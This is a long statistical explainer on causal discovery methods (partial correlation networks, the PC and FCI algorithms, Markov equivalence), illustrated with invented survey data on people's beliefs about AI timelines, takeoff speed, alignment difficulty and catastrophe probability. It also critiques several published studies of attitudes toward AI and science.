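Suppose 236 members of the invented population answer a survey. That is about the number of people expected to have answered all four kinds of question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If the plain correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability is .2, then z = √233 × arctanh(.2) ≈ 3.1, which is clearly significant. With takeoff speed as a control, the estimated partial correlation has to exceed about .13 to be significant. A weak direct influence of timelines, with a partial correlation of .05 for example, would usually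 go undetected, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two beliefs have no direct connection.

Causal discovery algorithms still treat such results as yes-or-no facts. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, therefore list correct test decisions as a fourth assumption, alongside the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency. They consider it arguably the most fragile in practice.

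### Controlling for everything at once

With four beliefs, it may seem safest to control each pair for both of the others. The general formula does this for any number of variables. Let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances, let K be its inverse, and let κij be the entry of K in row i and column j. The partial correlation between variables i and j, given all the rest, is

−κij / √(κii × κjj).

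In the invented example it gives these values:

| Pair of beliefs (invented data) | Direct influence | Plain correlation | Partial correlation given the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines and takeoff speed (S, F) | 0.5 | .50 | .46 |
| Takeoff speed and catastrophe probability (F, C) | 0.4 | .40 | .41 |
| Alignment difficulty and catastrophe probability (H, C) | 0.5 | .50 | .55 |
| Timelines and catastrophe probability (S, C) | None | .20 | .00 |
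| Timelines and alignment difficulty (S, H) | None | .00 | .00 |
| Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty (F, H) | None | .00 | −.22 |

In the first five rows, the partial correlations differ a little from the direct influences because they are on another scale. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (Epskamp and Fried, 2016) explains that each one is a regression slope multiplied by a ratio of residual standard deviations. The last row is easy to misinterpret. Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are unrelated in this population, but controlling for more variables has produced a partial correlation between them.

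The cause is the collider. As in the earlier invented sample of 400 respondents, holding catastrophe probability fixed makes its two causes dependent.

*The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for calculating K directly from the arrows of a causal graph with no hidden common causes. The other influences on C have a variance of 1 − 0.4² − 0.5² = 0.59, so the two arrows into C give κFH = 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.59 ≈ 0.34. With κFF ≈ 1.60 and κHH ≈ 1.42, the partial correlation between F and H is −0.34 / √(1.60 × 1.42) ≈ −.22.

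Surveying more people would not fix the error, which is in reading the dependence as causal. In the survey of 236 people, an estimate of −.22 would give z ≈ −3.4. A larger sample would make the link look even more certain, because the dependence exists in the whole population once catastrophe probability is held fixed.

Epskamp and Waldorp point out that an unexpected negative partial correlation may indicate a collider, because controlling for a variable that two causes both raise pushes the partial correlation between those causes downwards. This can also hide a genuine influence. Suppose we change the invented example so that expecting a fast takeoff leads people to think alignment is harder, because there would be less time to correct mistakes. If that influence were about 0.39 and the arrows into C were unchanged, the two beliefs would have a plain correlation of .39 but a partial correlation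 of zero. Such an exact cancellation is unlikely, but any influence between 0.3 and 0.45 would leave a partial correlation within .06 of zero, which a survey of 236 people would probably miss.

### The Gaussian graphical model

A Gaussian graphical model represents all these partial correlations as a network. Each variable is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their partial correlation, given every other variable in the data, is not zero. Psychologists often call this a partial correlation network, and usually draw thicker edges for stronger partial correlations.

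In a sample, no estimated partial correlation is exactly zero, so an unpruned network has an edge between every pair of beliefs. The number of quantities to estimate also grows quickly, from 210 for 20 nodes to 1,275 for 50 (*Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*, 2016). Researchers could run a significance test on each edge, but correcting for so many tests makes real edges harder to detect.

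Many use regularization instead, most often a penalty called the LASSO. Write V for the covariance matrix in the sample. The software looks for the K that maximizes

log det K − trace(VK) − λ × (the sum of |κij| over all pairs).

The first two terms measure how well K fits the data, and the last penalizes large entries. This penalty shrinks all the edge weights and sets some to exactly zero. A higher λ removes more edges, and researchers usually choose λ with a criterion that balances fit against the number of edges.

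Regularization is meant to remove edges that appear by chance. It is not designed to remove edges created by a collider, and with enough data the invented link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty would remain. A missing edge does not establish independence either, since the penalty may have removed a weak link. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026), a Bayesian analysis of 294 networks from 126 studies, found that a large proportion of the reported findings rested on weak evidence.

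Even a perfectly estimated network would not be a causal graph. *The Challenge of Generating Causal Hypotheses Using Network Models* (Ryan, Bringmann and Schuurman, 2022) observes that these networks are popular in large part because they seem to offer causal insight, though they are not presented as tools for causal discovery. One of the four common misconceptions it addresses is that a network is a causal skeleton, which is the causal graph without its arrowheads. In the invented example, the skeleton has three links and the network has four.

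The network also doesn't show which direction the causation runs. Even if the data included every common cause and no effects cancelled exactly, thirteen different causal graphs would give a network with these same four edges, ignoring the sizes of the links. Some of them depict bottom-line inference, with arrows from catastrophe probability to takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Hidden common causes would add many more possible graphs.

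Some of this ambiguity comes from always controlling for every other variable. In the invented survey, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are unrelated until catastrophe probability is held fixed, but the network shows only that they are related once it is. Directed graphs can represent both facts, and *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that they encode a different family of independencies from undirected networks. Park, Waldorp and Ryan (2024) write in *Discovering cyclic causal models in psychological research* that recent work has shown undirected networks are likely to do poorly at discovering causal graphs without loops.

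Redrawing Field's diagram with partial correlations would therefore remove some indirect edges, but it might also add spurious ones. One of Field's nodes is the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which people could apparently conclude from several of the other statements. If so, it is a collider, and every edge among its causes would be suspect.

A network supports claims about prediction. If it has no edge between timelines and catastrophe probability, then once a respondent's other answers are known, learning their timelines does not improve a linear prediction of their catastrophe probability (or, in a real sample, does not detectably improve it). This holds whichever way the causal arrows point.

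### Two networks of attitudes

Researchers already apply these methods to attitudes about AI and science. Fan, Sun and colleagues surveyed 982 nursing students at a Chinese university in September 2025 for *The Associations of Emotional Intelligence, AI Self-Efficacy, and AI Literacy*, published in June 2026. They computed twelve scores per student, four each for emotional intelligence, confidence in using AI ("self-efficacy") and AI literacy. After LASSO regularization, 54 of the 66 possible edges between scores remained.

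The paper's table of edges gives little support for its suggestion that self-efficacy may be a bridge between emotional intelligence and AI literacy. Self-efficacy is linked to emotional intelligence, with an edge of .22 between perceiving emotions and regarding AI as a helpful assistant. But none of the sixteen links between self-efficacy and literacy is stronger than .03, and the literacy scores nearly form a separate network. In this sample, an unpenalized partial correlation of .03 with ten controls would give roughly z = √969 × .03 ≈ 0.9, well short of significance.

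The strongest negative edge, −.35, joins the ethics and usage parts of the literacy scale. Fan and colleagues interpret it as caution, with students who worry about ethical problems using AI less. It seems unlikely that a collider created this link, as one did in the invented example. Converting the published edges among the four literacy scores back into plain correlations gives about −.5 for this pair, so the relationship is negative even without controlling for other variables.

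Caution is only one possible explanation. Students might, for example, become more wary of AI because they rarely use it. It is also odd that two parts of one literacy scale have such a strong negative relationship, so it would be worth checking that any negatively worded questions were scored in the right direction before looking for a psychological explanation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot establish causes and that the effects could equally plausibly run the other way, though they also call two of the scores "core driving nodes".

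In *Utilizing a psychological network approach to improve insights into science attitudes* (October 2025), Chambon and Rutjens propose using networks to combine separate lines of research on why people reject science. Their case study covers 23 countries and includes scepticism about vaccines, genetic modification, evolution and climate change, along with possible reasons for that scepticism, such as religious orthodoxy and low science literacy. This is the closest of these studies to a network of AI risk beliefs, because it models opinions on several technical questions together with the outlooks that might explain them.

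They state that edges from a one-time survey "cannot be interpreted as causal relationships", but suggest that the positive links among scepticism about vaccines, genetic modification and evolution could imply a feedback loop, in which each kind of doubt reinforces the others. The data are consistent with such a loop, but are no better evidence for it than for an unmeasured trait that raises all three. Epskamp and Fried warn that a hidden common cause tends to produce this kind of cluster of connected nodes. The links are also modest, at .21 between vaccines and genetic modification and no more than .10 between evolution and either of the others.

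Both studies also rank nodes by "strength", the sum of the absolute sizes of a node's links, and use the ranking to suggest what future interventions might target. In the invented example, the ranking is a poor guide to such targets. Takeoff speed has the highest strength (1.09), followed by catastrophe probability (0.96), alignment difficulty (0.77) and timelines (0.46). Takeoff speed comes first only because of its spurious link with alignment difficulty. Changing catastrophe probability would affect no other belief, because no arrows leave it. Timelines come last, although changing them would affect two other beliefs.

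Chambon and Rutjens cite intervention studies in which researchers used networks to find workable targets, and one in which changing a central node affected the nodes connected to it. Node strength may therefore be a reasonable way to choose which node to target first, but the causal evidence in those studies came from the interventions.

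## How does the PC algorithm turn independence tests into arrows?

The PC algorithm tests whether each pair of variables is independent when different sets of other variables are held fixed. It deletes the links between pairs that turn out to be independent, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. A Gaussian graphical model instead controls for every other belief at once.

### Where the algorithm came from

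Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out when two causal graphs are impossible to tell apart and used this to recover graphs from data. Their procedure, later called the IC algorithm, links two variables only if no set of the other variables makes them independent when held fixed. The search can be very long, because the number of possible sets for each pair rises from four with four beliefs to 262,144 with 20.

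In 1991, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published a faster method, PC, named after the initials of their first names. *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, by Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues, describes the IC algorithm and their own SGS algorithm as early versions of PC that were practical only for a few variables.

If neither of two variables directly influences the other, holding fixed all the direct causes of one of them makes the pair independent. Direct causes always have a link to their effect, so PC saves time by trying only sets drawn from the current neighbours of either variable, meaning the variables still linked to it.

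Spirtes and colleagues also recall that Pearl at first rejected a causal reading of these graphs, because unrecorded common causes might explain the associations. That concern still applies to PC, which assumes there are no such causes (causal sufficiency). PC also assumes the causal Markov condition and faithfulness.

### The steps

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain link.
2. Test every pair for independence with nothing held fixed, and delete the link if the pair is independent. Then test the pairs that still have a link while holding one neighbour fixed, then two, and so on. Each time a link goes, record the variables that were fixed at that moment. They are the pair's *separating set*. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours for a larger set.
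3. Find every triple X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no link. If Z is not in the separating set of X and Y, draw a collider, X → Z ← Y.
4. Give a direction to any other link that could point only one way without creating a new collider or a loop.

The last step uses three rules named after Christopher Meek:

- If X → Y – Z, and X and Z have no link, draw Y → Z. The opposite arrow would make Y a collider, which step 3 has ruled out.
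- If X → Y → Z and X – Z, draw X → Z. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
- If X – Z, and there are also two paths X – V → Z and X – W → Z with no link between V and W, draw X → Z. With the opposite arrow, the only way to avoid a loop would be to point V and W at X, which would create a new collider.

Meek (1995) proved in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* that these rules find every arrow that the independencies determine. If the rules leave a link without an arrowhead, some graph that fits the independencies has the arrow going one way and another has it reversed.

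### A run on the invented example

In the invented population, timelines (S) influence takeoff speed (F), and takeoff speed and alignment difficulty (H) both influence catastrophe probability (C). Suppose the tests always give the right answer for the whole population.

PC starts with all six links. With nothing held fixed, S and H are uncorrelated, and so are F and H. The algorithm deletes both links and records an empty separating set for each pair. The other four pairs correlate, so it tests them again with one neighbour fixed:

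| Pair (invented data) | Held fixed | Partial correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and F | C | .47 | Keep |
| S and C | F | .00 | Delete, and record F |
| F and C | S | .35 | Keep |
| F and C | H | .46 | Keep |
| H and C | F | .55 | Keep |

That leaves S – F – C – H. The deletions end here because a third round would need a linked pair in which one belief has two other neighbours, and there is none. The algorithm has run 11 different tests, while testing every pair with every possible set would have taken 24. It never tests F and H with C fixed because it has already removed their link, which is why it avoids the spurious link that appeared in the Gaussian graphical model.

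Two triples could now be colliders. In F – C – H, F and H were independent with nothing held fixed. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, they would have been correlated until C was fixed. C must therefore be a collider, so PC draws F → C ← H.

In S – F – C, the end beliefs correlated at first and became independent once F was fixed. A collider behaves in the opposite way, so F must be the middle of a chain or a fork. The arrow from F to C is already in place, and S – F can point either way: S → F → C is a chain and S ← F → C is a fork. None of Meek's rules applies, since no arrow points into S or F. The final output is

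S – F → C ← H.

Meek's first rule would apply if the invented survey had a fifth question, on support for pausing AI development, and people answered it based only on their catastrophe probability (C). Takeoff speed (F) and support for a pause would then be independent once C was fixed, so C could not be a collider between them. Because F → C is already in the graph, the rule would give C → support for a pause.

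### What the two remaining graphs say about reasoning

Four variables allow 543 causal graphs, according to OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*. The run has ruled out all but two.

In the first graph, which is the true one, people who expect AGI soon conclude that takeoff will be fast. In the second, people who expect a fast takeoff conclude that AGI will come soon. For instance, someone might believe that AI will greatly speed up AI research and infer that AGI is close. With S = 0.5 F + other influences, the second graph reproduces the survey exactly, including all the correlations among the four beliefs.

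Making everyone expect AGI sooner would raise catastrophe estimates in the first graph but not in the second. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes a method for such cases, called IDA, which calculates the effect separately for every remaining graph and reports the smallest size as a lower bound. Here the lower bound is zero for timelines and 0.4 for takeoff speed, which has the same effect in both graphs.

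Neither graph has an arrow from catastrophe probability to any other variable. If no common cause is missing from the survey, these invented respondents did not start with a catastrophe probability and fit their other beliefs to it. The evidence for this is the collider, which exists only because takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are unrelated.

### Markov equivalence and its cost

The two remaining graphs form a Markov equivalence class because they imply the same conditional independencies. Verma and Pearl proved that two causal graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. A chain and its reversal meet this condition, so they fit any dataset equally well. A larger sample would make the estimated correlations more precise but would not favour either direction.

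Pellet and Elisseeff (2008) contrast PC with score-based algorithms such as greedy equivalence search (GES). These algorithms have the same limit as PC because, as Meek points out, the standard scores are identical for equivalent graphs.

Equivalence classes are often small. The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes: one with no links, three with one link, six with two links and one with all three. Gillispie (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes for up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to graphs levels off at about 0.267, an average of just under four graphs per class. Classes with a single graph are the most common.

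These averages are little comfort for AI beliefs, because the size of a class depends on which links exist. Four cases show how much this matters:

| How people reason (invented cases) | What PC returns with perfect tests | Equivalent graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated premises each influence catastrophe probability | All three arrows | 1 |
| Catastrophe probability influences each of the other three beliefs | Three links, no arrows | 4 |
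| As in the main example, but fast takeoff also makes people think alignment is harder | Four links, no arrows | 8 |
| Every pair of beliefs has a direct connection | Six links, no arrows | 24 |

In the bottom-line case, the tests cannot confirm that catastrophe probability comes first. In one of the four equivalent graphs, timelines influence catastrophe probability, which influences takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. But catastrophe probability influences at least two other beliefs in all four graphs, so even an output without arrows would be evidence that people reason largely from the bottom line.

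The case with eight graphs is more worrying because the extra influence is so plausible. Once takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are linked, C no longer qualifies as a collider in step 3, and both arrows into it disappear. In two of the eight graphs, catastrophe probability comes first. With one sensible inference added to the invented population, PC can no longer distinguish between reasoning from premises and bottom-line inference.

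### A study that took its arrows from theory

Researchers who study attitudes to AI often draw the arrows first and then check how well the model fits the data. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. In their model, fear and general feelings about the singularity influence how good or bad people expect its consequences to be. These expectations influence attitudes towards AI, such as whether people think it is good or bad and safe or dangerous. The model also includes AI use as a predictor of these attitudes.

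The direction came from psychological theory, in which emotional reactions are fast and automatic and shape later judgements. That is a reasonable starting point, but Coelho and colleagues also describe influences in the other direction, writing that attitudes can affect how people interpret new information, which reinforces their feelings, and that seeing negative consequences would be expected to generate fear. They report no test of a reversed model.

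Such a test could not have settled the causal order in the central part of the model. Feelings correlate at .62 with expecting positive consequences and at .57 with attitudes, and those two correlate with each other at .58. Controlling each pair for the third score leaves partial correlations of .43, .33 and .35. All three are clearly different from zero in a sample of this size, so every pair keeps its link. Three variables that are all linked to each other can be put in six causal orders, and all six fit the data equally well. The good fit that Coelho and colleagues report is therefore no evidence that feelings come before expectations or that expectations come before attitudes.

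Another result suggests that the choice of direction could matter. Fear and positive attitudes have a correlation of −.30, but the model's estimate of fear's total effect on attitudes is +.32. If fear and attitudes both influenced feelings, feelings would be a collider. Fear would make feelings worse and positive attitudes would make them better, so holding feelings fixed would push the correlation between fear and attitudes upwards. This might explain the change of sign, though fear and feelings overlap so much that estimates of their separate effects may be unreliable.

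Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions from a one-time survey. They still recommend addressing fear and feelings to make attitudes more positive, which would work only if the influence runs from feelings to attitudes, as they assumed.

### How the order of the columns can change the arrows

One could try to infer the direction of the arrows by running PC on the survey data. The published correlations are enough for a rough attempt with five scores (attitudes, fear, feelings, positive consequences and negative consequences), using Fisher's z test at the 5% level.

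Taking the scores in that order, PC keeps six links. Feelings are linked to each of the other four scores, attitudes to positive consequences, and fear to negative consequences. Feelings are in the separating set of every pair that lost its link, so PC finds no colliders and draws no arrows.

If negative consequences are moved ahead of feelings in the list and nothing else changes, PC tries them first as the control when it tests fear and attitudes. The partial correlation is −.15 (p ≈ .06), just short of significance, so PC deletes the link and records negative consequences as the separating set. Feelings are not in that set, so PC draws fear → feelings ← attitudes. The same thing happens with fear and positive consequences, and Meek's rules then orient two more links. The output has the same six links as before, but five now have arrows, and attitudes influence feelings instead of the reverse.

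With perfect tests, the order of the variables would make no difference. Colombo and Maathuis explain that it matters in real samples because some test results are wrong, and the order determines which errors affect the graph. They ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast cultures, using 25 random orders. Each run found roughly 5,000 links. About 1,500 of these appeared in every order, and about 2,000 appeared in half of the orders or fewer. They also ranked possible causal effects and compared the rankings with experiments that disabled genes. Some orders did much better than a previously published analysis, while others did no better than guessing.

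Their remedy for unstable links is a version called PC-stable. The original algorithm updates each variable's neighbours as soon as it deletes a link, which can change the tests it runs later in the same round. PC-stable waits until the end of the round to update them. The surviving links then don't depend on the order of the variables, but the separating sets still can.

On the singularity data, with the five scores in their original order, PC-stable keeps the same six links but gives all of them arrows. When it tests whether fear and positive consequences are independent, attitudes is still a possible control and is the first one it tries. The partial correlation of −.14 is not significant, so PC-stable records attitudes as the separating set. In the resulting graph, feelings influence attitudes, as in the published model, but positive consequences influence feelings, the reverse of the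 published model.

Colombo and Maathuis also consider two stricter rules for drawing colliders. Both use every separating set made up of remaining neighbours, instead of just the first one found. The conservative version draws a collider only if the middle variable is in none of these sets, and marks the triple as ambiguous if it is in only some. The majority version draws a collider if the middle variable is in fewer than half.

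In the singularity data, feelings are in three of the four sets that separate fear from attitudes. The conservative version therefore marks the triple of fear, feelings and attitudes as ambiguous, and the majority version classifies feelings as a non-collider. Neither version draws any arrows for these five scores, which is probably right given how easily the other outputs changed.

### How one wrong test spreads

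An early mistake can make PC draw false arrows even when every link it deletes should be deleted. Suppose 236 members of the invented population answer the survey. The true correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability is .2, and a test at the 5% level would miss it about one time in eight. When that happens, PC deletes S – C in the first round. Neither belief directly influences the other, so the remaining links are correct. But the separating set is now empty, and it should contain takeoff speed.

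In step 3, PC would conclude that takeoff speed is a collider and draw S → F ← C. It would also draw F → C ← H, as before, so the two colliders disagree about the link between takeoff speed and catastrophe probability. Colombo and Maathuis use the same pattern of four variables to show how the order can decide the result. In the software they describe, whichever collider comes last overwrites the other:

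- If F → C ← H comes last, the output is S → F → C ← H. This is the true graph, but the arrow from timelines to takeoff speed is a lucky guess, since perfect tests would leave that link undirected.
- If S → F ← C comes last, the output is S → F ← C ← H. People now seem to work backwards from a high catastrophe probability to a fast takeoff, which nobody in the invented population does.

Software can instead mark the conflict with an arrowhead at both ends of the edge, which at least shows the analyst that a test went wrong. If the survey had not included alignment difficulty, there would have been no conflict, and PC would have returned S → F ← C with no sign that one of its arrows is false.

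Deleting a real link can also cause PC to keep a false one. The two variables stop being neighbours, so the algorithm may never hold the right variable fixed when it tests another pair. In a five-variable example from Colombo and Maathuis, one wrong deletion leads PC to skip the test that would have removed a false link, so the final graph lacks a real link and includes a false one.

The opposite mistake, finding a dependence that does not exist, tends to leave too many links and can also produce false arrows. Suppose chance made takeoff speed and alignment difficulty look related in the invented survey, and their link survived the later tests. Timelines and alignment difficulty would still be independent with nothing held fixed, so PC would treat takeoff speed as a collider between them and draw S → F ← H. The arrow from H to F would wrongly suggest that people infer a fast takeoff from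 hard alignment. Averin and colleagues warn that missed dependencies can have cascading effects, because they remove links and spoil the separating sets that PC uses to draw arrows. A stricter significance level makes missed dependencies more likely, because PC then needs stronger evidence to keep a link.

The significance level also does not measure how likely the finished graph is to be wrong, because PC runs many tests and uses the results of earlier ones to choose later ones. Spirtes and colleagues treat the level as a setting that guides the search, and typically run the algorithm at several levels to see which features of the graph stay the same.

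They did this with 45 samples of *Spartina*, a salt marsh grass, and 14 chemical measurements of each sample. Different regression methods had identified different measurements as important for growth. At significance levels of .05, .1 and .2, PC linked growth directly to only one of them, soil acidity. A greenhouse experiment from the same doctoral research partly confirmed this. Acidity affected growth at every level of salt, while salt affected growth only at pH 6, and almost none of the field samples had a pH between 5 and 7. This is encouraging evidence that PC can find the right links in a small sample. However, the direction of influence was established by growing the grass at different levels of acidity.

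## Can the tests tell a shared disposition from reasoning between beliefs?

The PC algorithm assumes that the survey measures every common cause of the beliefs, so it can never identify a shared disposition as the reason they correlate. The correlations may still contain evidence of one, because a shared disposition, reasoning from premises, and bottom-line inference produce different patterns.

### What each explanation predicts

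We call timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty the premises. In three invented populations, every premise correlates at .5 with catastrophe probability, so we cannot distinguish the populations by those correlations alone.

In one population, people form the three premises independently, so the premises are uncorrelated, and each influences catastrophe probability with a strength of 0.5. Catastrophe probability is a collider, so holding it fixed makes any two premises dependent, with a partial correlation of (0 − .5 × .5) / (1 − .5²) = −.33.

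In another case, people settle on a catastrophe probability and then adjust their belief in each premise to fit it, again with a strength of 0.5. Two premises then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Controlling for catastrophe probability removes this correlation, because 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

In the last case, an unmeasured disposition influences all four answers with a strength of √.5, or about .71, so any two answers correlate at .71 × .71 = .5. Holding catastrophe probability fixed lowers the correlation between two premises to (.5 − .25) / .75 = .33 but does not remove it, because people who give the same estimate still differ somewhat in their disposition.

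| How people answer (invented data) | Correlation between two premises | The same, given catastrophe probability | PC with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated premises influence catastrophe probability | 0 | −.33 | Three links, all with arrows |
| Catastrophe probability influences the premises | .25 | 0 | Three links, no arrows |
| A shared disposition influences all four answers | .50 | .33 | Six links, no arrows |
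| Premises influence one another and catastrophe probability | Not zero | Usually not zero | Up to six links, often no arrows |

A correlation of zero between two premises would be the most informative result. Both bottom-line inference and a shared disposition should make the premises correlate, so a zero would be evidence against both, unless some other influence cancelled the correlation. The simplest check on existing data is to correlate answers about takeoff speed with answers about alignment difficulty. About 400 people answered some version of both questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and in a sample of that size a correlation of .25 would give z ≈ 5.

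If the premises are correlated but become independent after conditioning on catastrophe probability, then catastrophe probability connects them. The tests cannot show whether it influences both premises (a fork) or is influenced by one and influences the other (a chain).

A correlation between premises that remains when catastrophe probability is held fixed is ambiguous. A shared disposition would produce it, but so would ordinary reasoning if the premises influence one another. The sign of the correlation helps a little, because if catastrophe probability is a collider, holding it fixed would by itself make the correlation negative. A positive correlation therefore needs another source, such as a disposition or an influence between the premises.

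### Why PC mistakes a disposition for direct influence

In the population with a shared disposition, fixing one other answer lowers the correlation between two answers from .5 to .33, and fixing both of the others lowers it to .25. If every pair of answers has the same correlation r, fixing k other answers leaves a partial correlation of r / (1 + kr). This shrinks with each extra answer fixed, but it would reach zero only if the disposition itself were fixed.

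With perfect tests, PC keeps all six links and draws no arrows, because it needs an unlinked pair to find a collider. It returns the same graph when every pair of beliefs has a direct connection. Averin and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with two variables that share an unmeasured cause. An algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency links them, although neither influences the other.

An analyst who makes that assumption might then put the beliefs in a sensible order (timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty, catastrophe probability) and estimate the arrows by regression. With S, F, H and C for the four beliefs in that order, the result would be

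F = 0.5 S + other influences,
H = 0.33 S + 0.33 F + other influences,
C = 0.25 S + 0.25 F + 0.25 H + other influences.

This model reproduces all six correlations exactly. It implies that making everyone expect AGI one standard deviation sooner would raise catastrophe estimates by 0.5 standard deviations, but in this population that change would have no effect on the estimates.

Surveying more respondents would not help the tests tell a shared disposition from reasoning between beliefs, because a direct effect and a hidden common cause can produce the same distribution (Ni, 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*). *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) says that in most real situations there is no reason to assume causal sufficiency, that is, to assume that there are no unmeasured common causes.

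Adding many similar questions can make PC's output more misleading. The 16 concerns about AI in Clearer Thinking's survey had an average correlation of .48. If every pair correlated at exactly .48 because of a single disposition, the partial correlation between two answers given the other 14 would be only .06. With a modest sample, the tests would fail to detect many correlations that small. PC would then delete some links and keep others largely by chance, and it might draw arrows on the remaining links.

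### FCI: allowing for hidden causes

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) does not assume causal sufficiency, though it still needs the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. It deletes links as PC does and then runs more tests, because with hidden causes, the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either one. It then looks for colliders and applies more orientation rules than PC does.

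FCI gives each end of a link its own mark. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, define the marks by what all the causal graphs that fit the independencies have in common, including graphs with hidden variables. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not influence the variable at the other end in any of these graphs. A plain end, or tail, means that it does in all of them, directly or through other variables. A circle means that it does in some and not in others. This gives four kinds of link:

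| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B, and B does not influence A. A hidden cause may also affect both. |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, and they have a hidden common cause. |
| A o→ B | B does not influence A. A may influence B, or they may have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| A o–o B | The tests do not settle whether either influences the other. |

For the main invented example, S → F → C ← H, PC returned S – F → C ← H. With the same perfect tests, FCI returns

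S o–o F o→ C ←o H.

The two arrowheads at C remain, so catastrophe probability does not influence takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. It cannot influence timelines either, because it is connected to them only through takeoff speed. So the evidence against bottom-line inference in this example doesn't depend on causal sufficiency.

The evidence that people reason from premises is weaker, because hidden traits could produce the same correlations. The circles at F and H mean that neither belief has to influence catastrophe probability. For example, reading essays about an intelligence explosion might make people expect both a fast takeoff and a catastrophe, while distrust of AI companies might make them expect both hard alignment and a catastrophe. If these two traits were unrelated, and people inferred their timelines from their views on takeoff, the survey would have the same correlations.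 Mani and colleagues say a lone collider provides an "acausal" discovery, because it shows only which influences are absent.

The link between timelines and takeoff speed is still more uncertain. A hidden trait that influenced each with a strength of .71 would produce their whole correlation of .5, even if neither influenced the other.

Some patterns of correlation do prove that a hidden cause exists. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) gives a four-variable example that can be applied to another invented survey of AI beliefs. Suppose timelines correlate with takeoff speed, takeoff speed with alignment difficulty, and alignment difficulty with catastrophe probability, but no other pair correlates. Takeoff speed must then be a collider, because timelines and alignment difficulty are both related to it but not to each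 other. By the same argument, alignment difficulty is a collider between takeoff speed and catastrophe probability. The link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty therefore has an arrowhead at both ends, and only a hidden common cause can explain it, unless the way respondents entered the sample created the correlation.

A disposition that affects all four answers leaves no such pattern, because every pair stays dependent whichever other answers are held fixed. FCI therefore keeps all six links and puts a circle at both ends of each. For a single such pair, Spirtes and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing interesting from the tests about how the two variables are causally related. FCI avoids PC's mistake here only by leaving the causal explanation of every link open, and it gives the same output when every pair of beliefs is directly connected.

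Bottom-line inference also produces only circles, but the missing links still imply that catastrophe probability must influence at least two of the premises, as in PC's equivalent graphs. This holds even if there are hidden causes. FCI leaves every mark as a circle because any one of the three links could be the exception.

However, the distinction depends on whether the partial correlations are exactly zero. Suppose a disposition explained 90% of the variance in catastrophe estimates, and each premise correlated at .5 with those estimates. Holding the estimates constant would hold the disposition nearly constant, and the partial correlation between two premises would be only .04. Few surveys could distinguish that from zero, so a disposition that strongly affects people's p(doom) can look like bottom-line inference. Noise in the answers can also make bottom-line inference look like a disposition.

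### When an arrow cannot be due to a hidden cause

A fifth question can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause for one link. Suppose the invented survey again includes the question on support for pausing AI development (P), and the answers depend only on catastrophe probability, with a strength of 0.6. FCI then returns C → P as part of a pattern that Mani and colleagues call a Y structure:

- Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are unrelated to each other, but both are related to catastrophe probability.
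- Both are also related to support for a pause, but not once catastrophe probability is fixed.

The name comes from the shape of the graph, in which two links meet at catastrophe probability and a third leads away from it.

Takeoff speed and support for a pause are independent once catastrophe probability is fixed, which rules out a collider between them. The arrow therefore points away from C, as it does with PC.

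The same test excludes a hidden cause of catastrophe probability and support for a pause. Suppose that catastrophe probability had no influence on support for a pause, and that they correlated at .6 only because people take both opinions from their friends. Takeoff speed would then be unrelated to support for a pause. Fixing catastrophe probability would create a partial correlation of

(0 − .4 × .6) / √[(1 − .4²) × (1 − .6²)] ≈ −.33.

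This would be obvious in a survey of 236 people, but a weaker hidden cause is harder to find. If catastrophe probability influenced support for a pause with a strength of .4 and the hidden cause supplied the remaining .2 of the correlation, the partial correlation would be −.11 for takeoff speed and −.14 for alignment difficulty. Even the test with alignment difficulty would miss the hidden cause about four times in ten.

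The Y structure shows that one influence is free of hidden common causes, but that influence is not between two of the four beliefs. The links from takeoff speed and alignment difficulty into catastrophe probability remain as uncertain as they were without the fifth question. Showing that takeoff speed influences catastrophe probability would require two unrelated causes of people's views on takeoff that are independent of catastrophe probability once takeoff speed is fixed.

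How people entered the sample also matters. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) notes that earlier proofs that the influence is unconfounded assume there is no selection bias, and it develops an extended pattern that doesn't need this assumption. A more basic limitation is that the Y structure needs two unrelated causes of catastrophe probability. If a disposition affects beliefs about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, those beliefs correlate and the pattern disappears.

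### Vanishing tetrads

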